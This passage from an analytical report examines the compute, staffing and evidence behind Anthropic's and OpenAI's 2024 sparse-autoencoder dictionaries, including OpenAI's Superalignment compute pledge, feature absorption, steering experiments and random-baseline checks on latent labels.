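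The largest omission may be the cost of running GPT-4 to collect the activations. Running a model on a token takes about a third of the compute needed to train it on that token, and OpenAI could stop five-sixths of the way through the network. OpenAI has not published how many tokens it trained GPT-4 on. If the number was 10 trillion, collecting 40 billion activations would take

$$\frac{40 \times 10^9}{10 \times 10^{12}} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.11\%$$

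of GPT-4's training compute, or $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. That is more than the sparse-kernel estimate for training the SAE itself.

OpenAI may have reduced this compute by reusing activations. It trained its ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small with eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. If it also used 6.4 billion distinct tokens for GPT-4, collecting their activations would take only $3.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. It could also have trained many SAEs on one set of activations, as DeepMind did. Running Gemma 2 9B on 16 billion tokens takes less than 1% of Gemma Scope's total compute, because DeepMind trained hundreds of SAEs on the resulting activations.

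The estimate also leaves out the experiments behind the recipe, most of which probably used far less compute than the main run. An SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on 8 billion tokens at the assumed width, takes $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP with sparse kernels. That is less than a thousandth of the main run, so hundreds of such experiments would not change the total much. Failed attempts at or near full size could add substantially to it, but OpenAI did not report how many there were. Some training at GPT-4 scale evidently went wrong, since Gao and colleagues found they had to limit the size of gradient updates to prevent instability and divergence at higher learning rates.

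Testing the dictionary takes compute too. Gao and colleagues called it "extremely expensive" to have GPT-4 check whether latents fire only on text that fits their descriptions, and used a much simpler method instead.

### The cost of finding every feature

Both labs thought their dictionaries were far from complete. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total number of features in Sonnet, but thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all, even in the one layer they studied. They expected finding all the features in every layer to take much more compute than training the model had. They said this "won't be tenable" and called for much more efficient algorithms. OpenAI said that reaching the billions or trillions of latents it might need would be challenging even with its improved methods.

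OpenAI's own numbers show how quickly the cost would rise. On GPT-4, the tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so total compute grows as $n^{1.65}$. Starting from the 16-million-latent run, and keeping the assumed width and sparse kernels, this trend gives the following for a single layer:

| Latents | Training tokens | FLOP | Relative to GPT-4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
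| 16.8 million | 40 billion | $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.08% |
| 1 billion | 570 billion | $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ | 70% |
| 1 trillion | 51 trillion | $1.2 \times 10^{30}$ | about 60,000 times |

These projections extend the trend far beyond the sizes OpenAI tested, so they are only useful as order-of-magnitude estimates. They are probably too low, because the starting run had not converged and the number of tokens must eventually grow about as fast as the number of latents. Still, they suggest that a billion latents at one layer, though not a trillion, would have been conceivable for a lab willing to spend almost as much compute as it had spent on the model.

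Covering more layers multiplies the compute required again. GPT-3 has 96 layers. If GPT-4 had the same number, training a 16-million-latent dictionary for every layer would take about 8% of GPT-4's training compute with sparse kernels and almost half without them. This makes Anthropic's claim easy to believe, since a complete dictionary would need many more latents and have to cover many more layers.

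Templeton and colleagues suggested two ways to reduce the compute. One is a *mixture of experts*, in which a small network first selects the group of latents relevant to a token, so that the SAE can skip the others. Gao and colleagues were also interested in this idea. It would reduce the compute for the encoder's forward pass, the one large operation that sparse kernels cannot avoid. With 1,000 equal groups and one used per token, that pass would take about a thousandth of the compute, plus the compute needed to choose the group.

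A mixture of experts would not reduce the amount of data needed, however. If GPT-4's training used 10 trillion tokens, running the model on another 51 trillion to collect activations would take about 1.4 times its original training compute, even if training the SAE took no compute. The other suggestion was therefore to learn rare features from fewer examples. Anthropic hoped to do this by using gradients from the model, which show how much each part of an activation affects the output. SAE training could then give more weight to reconstruction errors in the directions that affect the output most.

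### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI had promised far more compute for safety research than its SAE run used. On 5 July 2023, *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. That team's interpretability group developed the GPT-4 SAE.

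OpenAI called the new Superalignment team its main basic research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so the 20% of compute was for work on the problem and not necessarily for that team alone. The announcement did not explain how the company would spread the compute over the four years.

In May 2024, about three weeks before OpenAI published its SAE paper, the company disbanded the team. A few days later, Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Fortune, 2024) that the team had never received anything close to 20%. His sources, about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work, said that it got its compute from the ordinary quarterly budget and that OpenAI's leadership routinely rejected its requests for more between budget rounds.

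One of these people said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most in the final year. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

A 2026 New Yorker investigation found that the team received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, according to a summary in the technology newsletter Tech Brew. Leike said publicly that the team was short of compute, and both investigations found the same. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI as a whole broke its pledge, because the company never published a definition of the 20% or an account of how much compute other teams used.

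For a rough comparison, suppose all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 equaled only one GPT-4 training run, which is probably far too low. The pledged 20% would then be $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, enough for about 240 runs like the GPT-4 SAE run if they used sparse kernels, or 40 if they didn't. Even 1% to 2% of the total would cover between 2 and 24 runs, although the team's other projects also needed compute.

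OpenAI cut the 16-million-latent run short for lack of compute, but finishing it would also have taken only a small fraction of GPT-4's training compute, between 0.06% and 0.5% with sparse kernels and the assumed width. That estimate assumes the run needed 70 to 300 billion tokens to converge, as the rough extrapolation from smaller runs suggests, and so had 30 to 260 billion left. Gao and colleagues did not say whether the limit came from the company's budget, a deadline or a shortage of suitable processors. Because the amount was small by OpenAI's standards, the run's early end is better evidence of how much compute the team could get than of how much the company could have provided.

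## Counting the people and their time

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported how many hours its researchers spent on SAEs, but both labs ended their papers with a statement of who did what. These statements are the best public evidence of the labour involved, though turning them into person-years takes guesswork.

### What the author lists show

Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet has 26 authors. The original web version marks Adly Templeton and Tom Conerly as core contributors. Templeton and colleagues wrote that scaling SAEs had been "a major priority" of the interpretability team since its 2023 paper, eight months earlier. If all 26 had worked on nothing else for those eight months, the project would have taken about 17 person-years.

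The paper's authors clearly did not all spend the same amount of time on it. Seven are credited with only one task, and four of those seven helped to find safety-relevant latents, which could have taken days or months. The number of authors is also slightly uncertain, because the ready-made citation in the paper's appendix lists only 22 and omits four people who worked on the safety examples.

OpenAI's paper has nine authors. Leo Gao was the primary contributor, and Tom Dupré la Tour, Henk Tillman and Jeffrey Wu were core research contributors. Three others mainly gave advice, some of it very important. Gabriel Goh suggested using TopK, and Alec Radford suggested adding a floor to the scaling laws. Both suggestions may have taken little time, so hours worked are a poor guide to who shaped the project. The remaining two authors, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, led the Superalignment team, which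 included the interpretability group.

Author lists also leave people out. Gao et al. mention a colleague called Cathy, who helped search for safety-relevant latents, and Carroll Wainwright, whose idea and code Dupré la Tour developed further. Neither is an author. Anthropic thanked five people outside the author list for help with datasets, as well as the team that supported its computing cluster.

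### What the work consisted of

Leaving aside writing, diagrams and management, Anthropic's statement contains about 56 separate tasks. The grouping below is approximate, and another reader would draw some of the lines differently:

| Kind of work | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Job orchestration | 5 | Core scheduler, web page for tracking jobs |
| Data and training infrastructure | 7 | Collecting and shuffling activations, tensor parallelism, fixing failed tests |
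| Visualisation and research tools | 15 | Feature browser, steering interface, tools for tracing a latent's effects |
| Training experiments | 6 | Scaling laws, regular baseline runs, changes to the loss |
| Finding and describing latents | 13 | Searching with several prompts, mapping latents for places and famous people |
| Safety examples | 2 | Finding safety-relevant latents, steering with them |
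| Testing what latents mean and do | 5 | Checking that latents fire on the right text, measuring coverage of known concepts |
| Comparisons with neurons or other methods | 3 | Automated interpretability scores for latents and neurons |

Almost half the tasks are infrastructure or tools, and the share is nearly 60% with training experiments included. These percentages count tasks rather than hours, and implementing tensor parallelism, which splits one SAE across several processors, probably took much longer than finding a family of latents for famous people.

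How the authors divided the work also suggests that infrastructure was the main part of it. Everything under Conerly's name is infrastructure, tools or training, except for writing up and coordinating the section on training, and almost everything under Templeton's name also falls into those three categories. Fourteen of the 26 authors appear under the heading for infrastructure, tooling and core algorithms.

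Much of this work arose because producing a usable dictionary from a model took many steps. The team had to collect activations, shuffle them, train an SAE, find example texts for every latent and put the results on a web page. Each step needed the output of the one before and was split into many jobs on a shared cluster. The orchestration framework started and tracked these jobs automatically, and Templeton added a way to run only some of them.

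Conerly also persuaded the team to keep retraining a standard set of SAEs. Researchers could compare new ideas with these baselines and use them to detect when a code change had accidentally made training worse.

Only three of the 56 tasks compare latents with anything else. Two compare them with the model's own neurons, which is the easier comparison because researchers already knew that neurons are hard to interpret. The third compares them with probes built from a few examples. Jack Lindsey made that comparison for a few case studies, while also working on the scaling laws, building the steering interface and leading the steering experiments.

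This allocation suits a project whose main question was whether SAEs would work on a large model at all. So the evidence on whether they beat a tool that needs fewer resources came from a small part of one person's work.

### Making millions of latents browsable

Visualisation and research tools are the largest group in the table. Anthropic's June 2024 post on engineering explains why even displaying latents became difficult. To see what a latent responds to, a researcher needs the texts on which it fires most strongly, a random sample of weaker cases, and its activation on the surrounding words. One job could gather all of this for a few thousand latents.

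For the larger dictionaries, Anthropic used 100 million tokens of text. Fewer than 300 latents fire on an average token in the Sonnet SAEs, so a pass over that much text produces up to 30 billion activations to sort. Anthropic divided the work into four passes:

1. Each job takes one slice of the text and one group of latents. For every latent, it records the strongest activations and ten times as many random ones.
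2. A second set of jobs merges these records, which gives each latent its final list of examples.
3. A third set goes back through the text, one slice per job, and copies the model activations around each example into a separate file for each group of latents.
4. The last set reads those files, computes how strongly each latent fires on the surrounding words, and writes the data for the web page.

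Anthropic added the third pass later. Without it, a job handling one group of latents had to fetch examples scattered across the entire dataset and could not easily read only the parts it needed.

None of this is new computer science, as Anthropic said of its shuffling method. The labour came partly from solving many such problems quickly and partly from solving some of them more than once. Many research ideas fail, so the team built little infrastructure for an idea until it had shown some success. The first version of a tool was therefore often quick to write but unable to handle much more data, as with the shuffling jobs that eventually took days. This approach saves effort on ideas that fail but adds rebuilding work when an idea succeeds.

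In the post, Anthropic predicted that engineering would be one of the main bottlenecks in interpretability research. Anthropic had a reason to stress this because the post was meant to recruit engineers, but the contribution statement, which was written for a different purpose, also supports the prediction.

### A smaller group at OpenAI

OpenAI's four core researchers divided the work differently. Gao wrote the training code and its supporting systems, including the sparse kernels and the code that split SAEs across processors. He also ran most of the scaling and architecture experiments and designed a test of whether single latents match known concepts.

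The other three worked largely on baselines and evaluation. Dupré la Tour trained competing types of SAE, measured shrinkage and compared layers of GPT-2 small. Tillman tested whether simple explanations predict when a latent fires and worked on the infrastructure for collecting activations. Wu studied how switching off a latent changes the model's output, wrote the website for viewing latents and managed the core researchers.

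Evaluation therefore made up a larger share of the named work at OpenAI than at Anthropic. But most comparisons were with other SAE designs or with single coordinates of the residual stream. The statement lists no comparison with a linear probe trained on the full activation or with another steering method.

The difference in headcount does not show that Anthropic worked less efficiently, because its paper covers more ground, including a long survey of latents and experiments that trace how latents contribute to an answer. OpenAI's group may also have had more tools to start from. All four of its core researchers were among the 11 people credited with Transformer Debugger, an OpenAI interpretability tool from 2024 that Templeton and colleagues cite as a source of open SAEs for GPT-2.

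### How large the teams were

Of the three labs, only Anthropic has a published headcount for its interpretability team in 2024. The team had 18 members on 13 June, and Anthropic wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers, which would have enlarged it by almost 40%. The Sonnet paper, published three weeks earlier, had 26 authors, so at least eight came from other teams, unless people had left the interpretability team in the meantime.

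For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, only the size of the wider safety team is known, so the last column below contains estimates for those two labs:

| Lab | Published figure | Interpretability team in mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 18 on the interpretability team, June 2024 | 18 |
| OpenAI | About 25 left on the Superalignment team, May 2024 | Perhaps 5 to 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 to 50 on the AGI safety and alignment team, 2024 | Perhaps 6 to 12 |

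The low estimate for OpenAI includes only the four core researchers and Cathy. The high estimate comes from Transformer Debugger, which had ten authors besides Leike. Some of those ten may have belonged to other teams or left by May, so the true number was probably below ten.

A reasonable estimate for the size of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability subteam is 6 to 12 people. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes it as one of several subteams. The company's April 2024 paper on gated SAEs had eight authors, including Rohin Shah, who helped lead the wider team. A few authors may have been outside the subteam, and a few of its members may have worked on something else. A subteam of more than 12 would have been at least a quarter of a team that had several other research areas to staff.

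Based on these numbers, the Sonnet project probably took somewhere between 4 and 12 person-years. If all 18 members of Anthropic's team had spent the full eight months on it, that would be 12 person-years. This is probably too high, because the team was growing and had other projects, although people from elsewhere in the company also helped. If the 14 authors listed under infrastructure, tooling and core algorithms had spent half their time on the project, their share would be 4.7 person-years.

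OpenAI did not say when its project began. If four people worked on it full-time for eight months, the total would be 2.7 person-years. The actual total could be lower, because the same four people also worked on Transformer Debugger, or higher, if the project started before autumn 2023.

### The end of the Superalignment team

Fortune (2024) reported on 15 May that both leaders of the Superalignment team, Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist Sutskever, had announced their resignations. Leike announced his on 14 May by posting only the words "I resigned".

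Kahn instead dates Leike's resignation to that Friday, 17 May, probably because Leike posted again that day, this time at length. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as writing that the previous day had been his last at OpenAI.

According to Kahn, OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them within the company. Quartz reported that OpenAI said other research efforts would absorb the team's work. The SAE paper appeared on 6 June, 20 days after Leike's second post. Its first page still names the Superalignment Interpretability team as the group that ran the project.

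The contribution statement in the same paper lists both Leike and Sutskever as managers and leaders of the wider team. But Kahn's sources said Sutskever had not directed the team since Thanksgiving 2023, after he voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned, and that he had no access to its work. If they are right, Sutskever had little or no part in running the SAE project during its last six months. The sources also said no one else on the team had enough influence to secure its share of computing power, including the 20% that OpenAI had pledged.

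After the reorganisation, OpenAI's planned tests of its latents for monitoring and steering depended on people who had just lost their team and its leaders.

More departures followed. In August, Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the company's staff working on the safety of future, more general AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. The estimate was his alone, and he had resigned because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership. Those who had left included Wu, who had managed the SAE researchers and left less than three months after OpenAI published their paper. Fortune did not name Gao, Dupré la Tour or Tillman among the departures.

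## Testing whether latents mean what their labels say

A latent's label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", is a guess based on the texts on which the latent fires most strongly. An assessor who wants to rely on that label needs four checks:

- *Specificity*: when the latent fires, is the concept present?
- *Sensitivity*: when the concept is present, does the latent fire?
- *Causal effect*: does changing the latent change the model's output as the label suggests?
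- *A baseline that should fail*: does the same procedure give a low score to something with nothing to find, such as a model with random weights?

A latent can fire only on the concept in its label and still miss many mentions of that concept. Suppose a collection of texts mentions the bridge 1,000 times, and a latent fires on 400 of those mentions and on nothing else. Its specificity is 100%, but its sensitivity is 40%. Someone who reads only the texts on which it fires won't see the 600 misses.

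The papers also use conflicting terms for the first two checks. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, take the concept as the truth and score the latent as a detector of it. Gao and colleagues take the latent as the truth and score an explanation on how well it predicts the latent. Precision and recall therefore swap places:

| | Concept present when latent fires | Latent fires when concept present |
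|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Specificity | Sensitivity |
| Chanin and colleagues | Precision | Recall |
| Gao and colleagues | Recall | Precision |

### Specificity

Templeton and colleagues tested specificity in detail on four latents, labelled Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For each, they drew about 1,000 activations from the SAE's training data and asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than Sonnet, to grade how well the text matched the label:

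| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | The label relates to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted words |
| 2 | The label relates loosely to the highlighted words, or to the text near them |
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the highlighted words |

The strongest activations all matched their labels well, but the match got worse as activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fires faintly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit latent fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for a part. Templeton and colleagues suggested several possible reasons. The model might use weak activations to represent low confidence or related ideas, the SAE might separate features badly, other directions might interfere, or the label might be slightly wrong. The grades are not enough to distinguish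 these explanations. The team was not very worried, because the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

People write labels by looking at a latent's strongest activations, so good grades on those activations are the easiest result to get. Templeton and colleagues also said they chose these four latents because they were easy to interpret, and they claimed only that the four show that interpretable latents exist.

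For a fairer sample, "Scaling Monosemanticity" compared 100 random latents with 100 random MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote and tested the explanations, and automated interpretability scores were significantly higher for latents on average. Random latents also scored higher than neurons on the 0–3 rubric. In a manual check of 50 latents and 50 neurons, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

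A sample of 100 latents is enough to show a large difference between latents and neurons, but gives only a rough estimate of how many latents have good labels, because the margin of error on a proportion near one half is about 10 percentage points. A fault that affects one latent in several hundred would probably not appear in the sample, though it would affect thousands of latents in a dictionary of a million.

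The team also checked whether the SAE's latents merely duplicated neurons. For a random subset of latents in the 1-million-latent SAE, they computed the correlation with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so it accounted for at most 9% of the variance in the latent's activity. Most of these latents therefore didn't duplicate a single neuron, but this is little evidence that they were meaningful, since a random direction in the residual stream would probably also correlate weakly with every neuron.

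Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were less positive, writing that a large fraction of the random activations they looked at, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic". This is consistent with Anthropic's results, because a random activation is usually much weaker than a latent's top activations. But someone who looks up the latents active on a random token should expect many of the labels not to fit. Gao and colleagues thought that better techniques, more latents and longer training might fix this.

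### Sensitivity

Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring sensitivity and left most of it to future work. Measuring it requires a sample of texts about a concept, chosen without favouring those the latent already responds to. A latent may also look insensitive only because its label is too broad. They did run one basic check, in which they gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, with any English text in parentheses removed. In every case, the Golden Gate Bridge latent had the highest average activation of all the latents.

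Gao and colleagues warned that without this check, explanations that are too broad create an "illusion" of interpretability, because they cover every case in which the latent fires. For example, a latent might fire only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicts activity on every "stop" would still get a high score under the automated method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. If one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "can't", that explanation has a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%. Gao and colleagues expected the problem to get worse with scale, because latents in larger dictionaries are more specific, which makes a label more likely to be too broad.

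Neuron to Graph, an alternative to checking precision with GPT-4 that takes less compute, describes a latent as a set of short word patterns. It takes up to 16 texts on which the latent fires and cuts each one down to the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with a blank. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard. Another 16 activating texts are used to measure recall.

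In one published example, a latent fires on words such as "pranks" and "puns", and its patterns have a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. When a pattern occurs, the latent almost always fires, but the patterns cover only a little over half the cases in which it fires. Another published latent fires on parts of dates, times and codes, and its patterns have a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Scores that low could mean that the latent has no consistent meaning, or that its meaning is too complex for word patterns to capture. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the method captures only very simple patterns.

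The main results come from GPT-2 small, where dictionaries with more latents in total and fewer active per token were generally easier to explain. TopK SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU SAEs of the same size and similar sparsity, while their precision was at most 10% lower. The measure can be misleading for latents that fire on a large share of tokens. Their patterns score well because almost any prediction is right, which made a dictionary of 2,048 latents with 512 active at a time look easy to explain.

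Gao and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test that penalises both kinds of error. They replaced each latent's real activation with the value its explanation predicted, decoded the result and ran GPT-2 small on it. The model's predictions were better than an explanation based on pairs of adjacent tokens would allow, and they improved with larger and sparser dictionaries. The test is well designed for an assessor because it measures how much of the model's performance survives when only the explained part remains. But the explanations available at the time were too simple for an assessor to learn much about GPT-4 from it.

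### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues found one cause of low sensitivity, which they called *feature absorption*. It arises when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a model that represents both the word and its first letter has two features active on it. An SAE could use one latent for each feature, but it can be sparser if the "short" latent also carries the S direction and the "starts with S" latent stays off.

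Suppose the two features are perpendicular directions of length one, $s$ and $t$, so the activation on "short" is $s + t$. With separate latents, each has a value of 1, and the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single combined latent with direction $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ and a value of 1.41 also reconstructs the activation perfectly, but with a 29% lower L1 penalty. The S latent's encoder can use the direction $s - t$, which gives 1 on other words with the S feature and 0 on "short", so the latent stays off there. JumpReLU training also favours the combined latent because it penalises the number of active latents, and TopK training favours it because it frees a place for another latent.

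Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy setting with four known features in 50 dimensions. One feature was active in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever that rarer feature was present. The other two latents were unaffected. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setup.

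"A is for Absorption" tested SAE latents on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of tokens because the right answer is always known. It used the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents. For each letter, it trained a linear probe on the model's activations and picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. None of the SAEs matched the probes at identifying first letters. SAEs with few active latents per token tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, and SAEs with many active latents tended to have the reverse.

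In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a clear "starts with S" latent, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as latent 6510's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

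To confirm that the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues set latent 1085 to zero and measured how much the model still favoured S over other letters. This had a far larger effect than setting any other latent to zero. After they removed the S component from the latent's direction, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. A label such as "the word short" therefore omits something the model relies on. The label "starts with S" is too broad for latent 6510, which does not cover every word that starts with S.

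They then counted cases of absorption automatically. A case qualifies if every latent for the letter stays off, the probe still classifies the token correctly, and one other latent that points partly in the probe's direction has a much larger effect than the rest. This method probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly. It also works only up to layer 17 of the model's 26, because in later layers the information about the letter has already moved to another token.

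Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets trained on Llama 3.2 1B (L1 and TopK) and Qwen2 0.5B (L1). It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. This is worrying for the labs' dictionaries, since Anthropic's largest has 512 times as many latents as the widest SAE tested, and OpenAI's has 256 times as many. Nobody has published absorption rates for either. It is also unclear how the Sonnet SAEs compare in sparsity, because Templeton and colleagues reported only that an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

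First letters may be an unusually bad case, because every word has one and thousands of specific latents can absorb it. But more important concepts have the same structure. Phishing implies deception, for example, so a general deception latent could stay off when a latent for phishing emails is on. Chanin and colleagues warned specifically about using latents to detect deception, and cited Anthropic's July 2024 notes, which had already reported that recall was worse than one would naively expect.

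In 2025, Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed Matryoshka SAEs, a partial remedy for absorption that trains nested dictionaries together. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct activations without the more specific latents in the larger ones, so its general latents cannot stay inactive where a specific latent would otherwise fire. The team reported much less absorption. Google DeepMind adopted the method for Gemma Scope 2, but the dictionaries from 2024 were trained without it.

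### Steering and ablation

Steering provides the best-known evidence that Anthropic's labels are meaningful. Templeton and colleagues split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error. At every token, they set one latent in the reconstruction to a chosen value, left the error unchanged, and ran the rest of the model on the altered activation.

Setting the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed value made Sonnet describe itself as the bridge. On 23 May 2024, two days after the paper came out, Anthropic released a version of this model for 24 hours as Golden Gate Claude. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The public could try this intervention on many prompts, but only with a latent that Anthropic had chosen.

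The tests of the code-error latent were more thorough because they looked for ways the label could be wrong. The latent fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it does not simply detect typos. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. When the latent was set to three times its maximum activation, Sonnet invented an error message for correct code. When it was set to minus five times its maximum, Sonnet gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. With the same negative setting and a slightly different prompt, Sonnet rewrote the code correctly, though Templeton and colleagues said this result was sensitive to prompt details.

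Another latent fires on functions that add numbers, even those that do so only by calling another function. When the team set it to five times its maximum activation on code that multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet output 3, with an explanation that the function returns a sum. This is strong evidence for the label because, if the label is right, the intervention should produce this specific wrong answer, not just a change of topic.

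Most of the steering results are more open to interpretation. Templeton and colleagues tried different strengths for each latent, usually between −10 and 10 times its maximum, and judged the outputs by reading them. They did not use a fixed strength, rate outputs blind or count failures. Interesting effects typically required values outside the range the latent normally reaches. They suspected that this was because several related latents are usually active together, while steering changes only one. At about 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense.

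An effect can also be useful without confirming the label precisely. When asked to forget a word, Sonnet replies that it has, although it cannot. When the team increased the activation of a latent labelled "internal conflicts and dilemmas", Sonnet revealed the word and said that it could not forget. This result is plausible given the label, but few people would have predicted it from the label alone.

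*Ablation* sets a latent to zero to test what it does at its normal strength. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents whose ablation most weakened the correct answer represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the question was about his team's biggest rival, ablating the latents for California and Los Angeles had little effect, as their labels would suggest. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked. On other prompts, ablation mostly identified latents related to the words of the prompt or the output.

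These experiments also show that a strongly active latent may have little effect on the model's output. In the first Kobe Bryant prompt, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effect. Across that prompt and one about a person's mood, the correlation between activation and ablation effect was 0.12. The labels of the most active latents may therefore indicate what the text is about without explaining why the model answered as it did.

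Gao and colleagues asked instead whether removing a latent changes only a few of the model's predictions. On GPT-2 small, they switched off latents one at a time and recorded the change in the score of every vocabulary token at 16 positions. They summarised these changes as the effective share of scores affected:

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\sum_j |\Delta_j|}{\sqrt{\sum_j \Delta_j^2}}\right)^2$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is the change in one score and $N$ is the number of scores. If a tenth of the scores change by the same amount and the rest stay the same, the result is 10%. The result was between 10% and 14% for latents, compared with 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream. This shows that latents have more focused effects than coordinates, but coordinates are a weak baseline, and the measurement doesn't involve labels.

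### Baselines that should fail

Good scores mean little if latents from a model that has learned nothing also score well. Bricken and colleagues tested for this in 2023 using a model with shuffled weights, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported such a control for its production model in 2024.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues compared SAEs on trained Pythia models of many sizes with SAEs on versions whose weights had been randomised in several ways. In many settings, the two groups had similar automated interpretability scores and reconstruction quality. The researchers concluded that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found features the model learned. They recommended random baselines as a routine check, along with measures of how abstract the latents are.

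This is probably because a random transformer still passes on information about its input. Different tokens produce different activations, so an SAE can learn a latent for a particular word, and a label like "fires on the word *short*" is easy to write and confirm. A label gets a high automated score if it correctly describes when the latent fires, whether the pattern comes from the model's computation or just from the input.

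Defenders of the labs' results can therefore reasonably reply that a random network would not be expected to represent the Golden Gate Bridge in the same direction for English, Greek and Japanese text, let alone photographs, or to represent a misspelled variable and a division by zero as the same kind of thing. Such latents almost certainly reflect something Sonnet learned. But these are selected examples, and the comparison of 100 random latents with 100 neurons does not show how many latents are like them, because a dictionary full of single-word latents could also beat neurons.

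*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a control that randomises parts of the SAE instead of the model. One baseline freezes the decoder at random directions, and another freezes the encoder. Both did only modestly worse than fully trained SAEs when their reconstructions replaced the real activations. A third baseline, whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting point, closely matched trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them.

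The frozen baselines also came close to trained SAEs when the researchers used the five most relevant latents to classify text by concept, trailing by 3% to 8%. Training helped, but good reconstruction and a reasonable classification score are weak evidence that an SAE has found directions the model itself uses, because mostly random directions do nearly as well.

### Different training runs, different latents

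If a dictionary lists the features a model uses, a second training run should produce roughly the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. They found the same effect across several layers of three language models, two datasets and several SAE designs.

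SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. This suggests that Anthropic's L1 SAEs for Sonnet are more reproducible than OpenAI's TopK SAEs for GPT-4, though both are far larger than the SAEs tested and were trained on the residual stream instead of an MLP block.

A latent that appears in only one run can still have an accurate label, because two dictionaries may divide the same activations in different ways. Paulo and Belrose therefore recommended treating an SAE as a useful way to break down activations, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. Anthropic's three dictionaries for Sonnet, which differ in size and not just in seed, also vary in how they divide activations. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

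Low overlap could also have a more harmless cause. If a model has far more features than an SAE has latents, each run may learn different rare features. Latents for common concepts should then recur from run to run, and overlap should rise as dictionaries grow. If the latents for common concepts also change with the seed, the labels depend partly on chance. A lab could test which explanation is right by training one of its large dictionaries twice with different seeds, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published such a comparison.

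## Testing how much of the model a dictionary captures

Even if every label were accurate, the labelled latents might cover only a small part of what the model represents. The labs' published figures for coverage range from 10% to 98%, mainly because each uses a different point of comparison:

| Measure | Dictionary | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | Claude 3 Sonnet, all three sizes | At least 65% | Always predicting the mean activation |
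| Loss recovered | GPT-4, 16 million latents | 98.2% | Setting the activation to zero |
| Compute-equivalent loss | GPT-4, 16 million latents | About 10% | GPT-4's own pretraining compute |
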